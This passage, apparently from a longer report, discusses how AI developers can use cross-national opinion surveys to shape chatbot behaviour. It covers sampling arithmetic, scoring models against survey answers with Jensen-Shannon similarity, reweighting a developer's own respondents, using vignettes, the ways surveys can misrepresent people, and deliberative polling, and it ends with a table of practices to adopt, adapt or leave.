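The figure for weights is the weakest. Gallup's 2025 figure for Bosnia and Herzegovina was about 1.5. At that level the developer would need 1,215 interviews per country, or about 18,200 in total, to keep its margin of error at ±4 points. Budgeting for that number would be sensible.

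The plan also assumes that the sampling frame covers everybody. If the frame misses 5% of adults, the uncertainty in the national figure grows by up to ±2.5 points. The plan also omits how many people interviewers must approach. At the response rates Gallup reported for 2025, completing 1,020 interviews means approaching about 1,400 eligible people in Eastern Africa and about 34,000 in Northern and Western Europe.

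A margin of ±4 points is enough for many decisions. If 62% of respondents in a country want a chatbot to tell users when it is unsure, the developer can be confident that most people there do. Comparisons between countries are less precise, because the margin for a difference between two countries is √(4² + 4²), or about ±5.7 points. Fifteen countries also make 105 pairs, so about five would appear to differ by chance even if opinion were the same everywhere. The developer should decide in advance which comparisons matter.

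Results for users and non-users are less precise too. In Gallup's median country, 57% had never tried AI. At that rate, the plan would produce about 580 interviews with non-users and 440 with users, with margins of error of about ±5 and ±6 points. In Bangladesh it would reach only about 100 users, with a margin of almost ±13 points.

Specific cases need a different arrangement because 20 are too many to ask one person. The developer could write 20 cases and show each person five at random. Each case would then have about 255 respondents per country and a margin of about ±8 points, which is too wide for national policy. Across all 15 countries, each case would have more than 3,800 respondents and a margin of about ±2 points if countries were weighted equally. The survey could therefore show each country's views on broad questions and which cases people find difficult overall, but not each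 country's view on every case.

Interviewers have to read the cases aloud to people who cannot read, and two long chatbot answers are hard to compare by ear. In a home interview, short descriptions such as "the chatbot refuses and suggests a doctor" would probably work better than full transcripts.

The choice of countries matters as much as the arithmetic. The 15 most populous countries have nearly two thirds of the world's people, but several, such as China and Ethiopia, are hard to survey. The developer could instead choose two or three countries in each world region, some with high AI use and some with low. That would better show how opinion varies, but the results would describe only those 15 countries, and the developer should not present them as the world's opinion.

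The size of the plan is not unusual for the industry. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025) reports that Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 21,000 people in 21 countries. At the published prices for face-to-face interviews, the plan's 15,300 interviews would cost roughly $1 million to $2.7 million.

### Scoring models against survey answers

Reusing data costs far less. Developers have done this mainly by giving a model the same questions as the public and measuring the distance between the answers. An early example is GlobalOpinionQA, the set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Durmus and colleagues put together for their 2023 test. It includes the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The researchers recorded the probability that their model gave to each answer, and calculated:

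similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they do not overlap. To calculate it, a researcher averages the two sets, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. A country's score is the average similarity over many questions.

The score can penalize a model for being consistent. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 99%. Its similarity is about 0.82 to a country where 90% agree, but only about 0.55 to one where 60% agree, although its usual answer matches the majority in both. To score perfectly in the second country, it would have to disagree in 40% of its conversations. Few users would want a chatbot that changes its opinion at random to reflect a divided public. A low score can therefore mean that the model's usual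 answer is unusual, or only that the model is consistent.

Later research also used the World Values Survey. "Which Humans?", by a team at Harvard University, found that a model's answers were closest to those of Western societies, according to MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*. In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the survey's questionnaire to 25 leading models and placed them on a map that researchers use for countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing personal freedom and tolerance.

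Most models landed in the secular and freedom-minded corner. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went even further than Sweden, and that no model matched the values of Latin American or African countries. Tunguz notes that the models also differed from one another. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, Claude partially disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long extracts from the article.

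A developer should be careful about what it concludes from such a map, because the language and format of the questions can change the answers. Hannah Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. Answers in a country's language favoured its government more when the country's media were less free, which an English-only test would miss. When asked whether schools should teach children about gender identity, Claude set out the arguments and declined to take a side. A test that requires one of four answers would either discard that response or force the model to give one it would not normally give.

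The greatest uncertainty is whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues point out in *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* that most checks vary only details such as sentence structure or the order of the options, while real use changes the whole task. A model may call religion unimportant on a questionnaire and still write a respectful wedding speech for a devout couple. A developer would learn more from having people in the couple's religious community judge the speech than from the questionnaire.

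These scores are still useful as a warning. If a model's answers on family obligations are far from those of every African country surveyed, the developer has reason to check how it handles family disputes for African users. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes that regulators monitor models this way, with standard prompts and human samples from different countries, though its framework is not fully working yet. The scores seem much less suitable as a training target, because matching a country's average answer to a questionnaire is a different aim from serving its people well.

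### Reweighting a developer's own respondents

A developer can also use survey data to correct its own sample in ways that weighting by age and education can't. It includes a few questions from a national survey in its own questionnaire, then weights respondents so that the overall distribution of their answers matches the national one.

Suppose half of a developer's American users say that AI worries them. If 70% of the worried users and 40% of the others want a chatbot to be cautious about medical questions, overall support is 55%. TecnoAndroid reports that, in Gallup's survey, 74% of Americans who had heard of AI were worried. Weighting the developer's users so that 74% are worried raises overall support to about 62% (0.74 × 70% + 0.26 × 40%).

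This weighting is an improvement, but it assumes that worried users and worried non-users want the same thing. About a third of Americans have never tried AI. If 85% of the worried non-users favoured caution, true support for caution would be about 66%. The weighting would have corrected seven of the 11 points of error, and the developer could not detect the other four from its own data.

The views of heavy and light AI users do not necessarily predict what non-users think. In Gallup's survey, 68% of Americans who use AI every day were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users. The figure for people who had never used AI was 74%, so extending the trend among users would have overestimated their worry. The gap between daily users and people who had never used AI was much larger on trust. TecnoAndroid reports that 45% of daily users in the United States trusted AI's answers, compared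 with 8% of those who had never tried it.

Large corrections also reduce precision. If rural people make up 40% of a country but 2% of a developer's sample, each rural respondent needs a weight of 20. In a sample of 1,000, 20 rural respondents would determine 40% of the result. The design effect would be about 8.4, and the effective sample size about 120.

Some groups cannot be weighted because the sample contains nobody from them. In Malawi, 88% of people had not heard of AI when Gallup asked, so no sample of AI users includes them. Reweighting is therefore a reasonable way to improve results for countries where most people use AI and the developer has current national data, but elsewhere it mostly makes a narrow sample look broad.

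### Do people have opinions about how a chatbot should behave?

One objection to all of these methods is that the developer would be building its product on opinions people made up on the spot. Most people have never considered whether a chatbot should imitate a living politician, for example, but many will answer anyway to be polite.

People admit uncertainty when a survey allows it. When Pew asked in 2026 whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs, 14% of both Americans and Poles were unsure, according to Rediff. In Peru, only 74% expected more jobs, fewer jobs or little change. Jobs are a fairly familiar subject, so the share without an opinion on chatbot behaviour is probably higher.

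A developer can measure how often people answer without a firm opinion. It can offer "I don't know" as an answer and publish how many people chose it. It can ask about a chatbot setting that doesn't exist. If 20% of people give an opinion on that setting, small differences in answers about real settings mean little. It can also ask 200 people the same questions again two weeks later. If a third of them change their answer to a question, the answers to that question are too unstable to base a rule on.

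Rewording questions also helps. Someone who has never heard of chatbots can still say whether a pharmacist should tell a stranger the maximum dose of a painkiller, or whether an official should admit to being unsure. These answers don't transfer directly to software, which answers millions of people and cannot see who is asking. But collecting them is a better way to learn the values of most Malawians than leaving those people out.

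### From general values to specific cases

Even firm opinions may be too general. Knowing that most people value both honesty and kindness does not tell a developer how a chatbot should respond to a grieving widow's bad poem. World Values Survey items are broad by design, so they have this problem more than most.

The usual remedy is to use vignettes, which are short invented cases. The developer describes a situation and changes one detail at random. For example, half of the respondents read about a nurse asking about a medication dose, and the other half read about an anonymous user asking the same question. With 1,020 interviews per country and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error for the difference between the two halves is about ±8 points in one country and about ±2 points across 15 countries. The developer can change several details at once, such as the person's job, the drug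 and the reason for asking, and still estimate the effect of each from the whole sample. The World Values Survey's call for its eighth wave invited such experiments.

Vignettes show which details matter to people, and developers can base rules on those details. If changing the asker's job shifts answers by 30 points and changing the reason for asking shifts them by three, the rule should depend on the job. Vignettes cannot cover every situation, and people may judge a two-line story differently from a real conversation. Rankings of actual responses, like the rankings OpenAI collected, are better for detailed judgments.

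### Can surveys harm the people they describe?

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, argue that surveys about AI can misrepresent people, especially minorities, and give companies an easy way to claim that the public took part. They reviewed 44 academic papers that used such surveys. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but used the term inconsistently. Thirty-eight did not report testing their questions beforehand, and 11 had no author from the countries studied.

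They were equally critical of their own pilot survey, which recruited 50 people in each of six countries through Prolific. They removed 12 responses that looked AI-generated or copied from the internet. They say they could have advertised the study as covering "six continents", though the results did not justify the phrase.

A clear example of harm comes from health research in Britain, where one national survey found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The majority group showed no such discrepancy. A health service that relied on the lower figure might conclude that these women needed no help to stop smoking. Small numbers probably explain some of the difference, since in a group of 60 women, 1% is about one smoker and 6% is about four. Translation and the choice of interviewers may explain more.

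A careful survey organisation can avoid many of these faults. It can interview extra people from small groups and weight their answers to match each group's real share of the population, as Pew Research Center did with Jewish, Muslim and Asian adults in the United States in March 2025. Afrobarometer works through national partners, and Gallup tested its AI questions with local interviewers. Tahaei and colleagues did not review research by Pew or Gallup, but suggest this as future work. However, AI developers often recruit people online, as the academic researchers did, so most of the criticism applies to them.

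Better sampling doesn't address the complaint about power. Tahaei and colleagues cite Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, on which surveys reach the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation", where people give answers and somebody else decides. Participants rarely learn the results. A developer can at least send them the findings, tell them what it changed in response, and involve people from the countries concerned in writing the questions. That would still be consultation, and the developer should not call it public control.

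### An average is not an instruction

The World Values Survey includes the statement that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In some countries many people agree. If an employer there used a chatbot to sort applications, a developer that followed local opinion would make the chatbot favour men. The developer should refuse, however large the majority, because women's claim to fair treatment does not depend on how many people support it.

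The survey can still be useful. The developer might learn from it that its chatbot needs to explain its reasons carefully in that country, or that employers will try to get round the rule. Questions of tone, formality or how readily a chatbot offers advice don't put anyone's rights at stake, so there is little reason to overrule what most people want. The difficult cases are in between, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion. Before fieldwork, a developer could sort its questions into those where it will follow the result, those where the result is one consideration among several, and those where it only wants to know what people think. If it sorted them after seeing the answers, it could easily follow only the convenient ones.

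A survey can also ask who should decide. Pew Research Center's question on trust in regulators is a start, but the answers depend on who is in power. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Those figures could reverse after an election, so a developer that hands a decision to whichever institution people trust most would need to ask again regularly.

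### What deliberation does better

Deliberation means that participants receive information, hear opposing arguments and discuss the question before they answer. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample, bring some of its members together for discussion, and survey them again.

Deliberation deals with the problem of missing opinions better than any questionnaire, because people have time to form them. Participants can also work through a difficult case together, explain where they would draw the line, and object to the question itself, which the "hopeful or worried" test showed that people want to do. But deliberation gives organisers more influence. Whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can push the discussion in one direction, and confident speakers may dominate. After two days of briefings, participants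 also no longer think like the wider public. Their conclusions show what people might think if they knew more, which is an interesting guide to policy but a poor forecast of how users will react to a new model.

Discussion also doesn't stop a majority from outvoting a minority. If a group votes 60 to 40 after a weekend of discussion, 40 people have still been outvoted, although the developer now knows their reasons and may find a rule both sides can accept.

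The two methods work well together if the developer picks 200 of the 1,020 people interviewed in each country at random for an online discussion, then asks everyone the same questions again. The margin of error for the difference between the 200 and the rest would be about ±8 points before design effects, so data from one country would reveal only large changes. The earlier interviews would also show whether the people who accepted the invitation differed from those who declined. If discussion hardly changes opinion on a question, the cheaper survey is enough for that question in future. Large changes would be a reason to treat survey answers on the subject as provisional.

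### Which practices to take over

The table lists the main practices of the four survey programs and whether an AI developer should adopt, adapt or leave each one. Most of the practices to leave either save money in ways that hide problems or take too long for a product that changes every few months.

| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target population in writing before collecting anything | Adopt | Without it, nobody can tell whom the results describe |
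| Choose people at random from a frame | Adopt | A developer can do this with its own accounts almost for free |
| Set an effective sample size and have outsiders review the design | Adopt | It stops a contractor from saving money with a few large clusters |
| Test questions in interviews with users and non-users | Adopt | Only 48 interviews led Gallup to change several questions |
| Publish the questions, data and a list of exclusions | Adopt | Readers have little other reason to trust a company's survey about its own product |
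| Interview extra people from small groups and weight them back | Adopt | A national sample includes too few of them to report on |
| Visit homes in randomly chosen areas | Adapt | Hire a fieldwork company, and do it only where phones and online panels miss too many people |
| Skip people who have not heard of AI | Adapt | Ask them about similar situations with human advisers instead |
| Name different AI tools in each country | Adapt | Keep at least one example the same everywhere, to help with comparisons |
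| Use simple yes-or-no questions | Adapt | They suit feelings and phone calls, but specific behaviour needs vignettes |
| Repeat the same questions for decades | Adapt | Keep a small core and replace the rest as products change |
| Weight answers to match the population | Adapt | It improves a random sample but cannot turn volunteers into one |
| Count every country equally in combined figures | Adapt | Publish a population-weighted figure beside it if one default has to serve everyone |
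| Let outside sponsors add questions | Adapt | Keep the developer's questions separate from those an independent committee controls |
| Choose households by random route | Leave | Some households have no chance of selection, and listing them all costs only somewhat more |
| Spread a wave over several years | Leave | Answers about AI from 2024 and 2027 are not comparable |
| Replace unreachable areas without naming them | Leave | The sample looks complete when it is not |
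| Print a margin of error for volunteers | Leave | The number says nothing about how they differ from everyone else |
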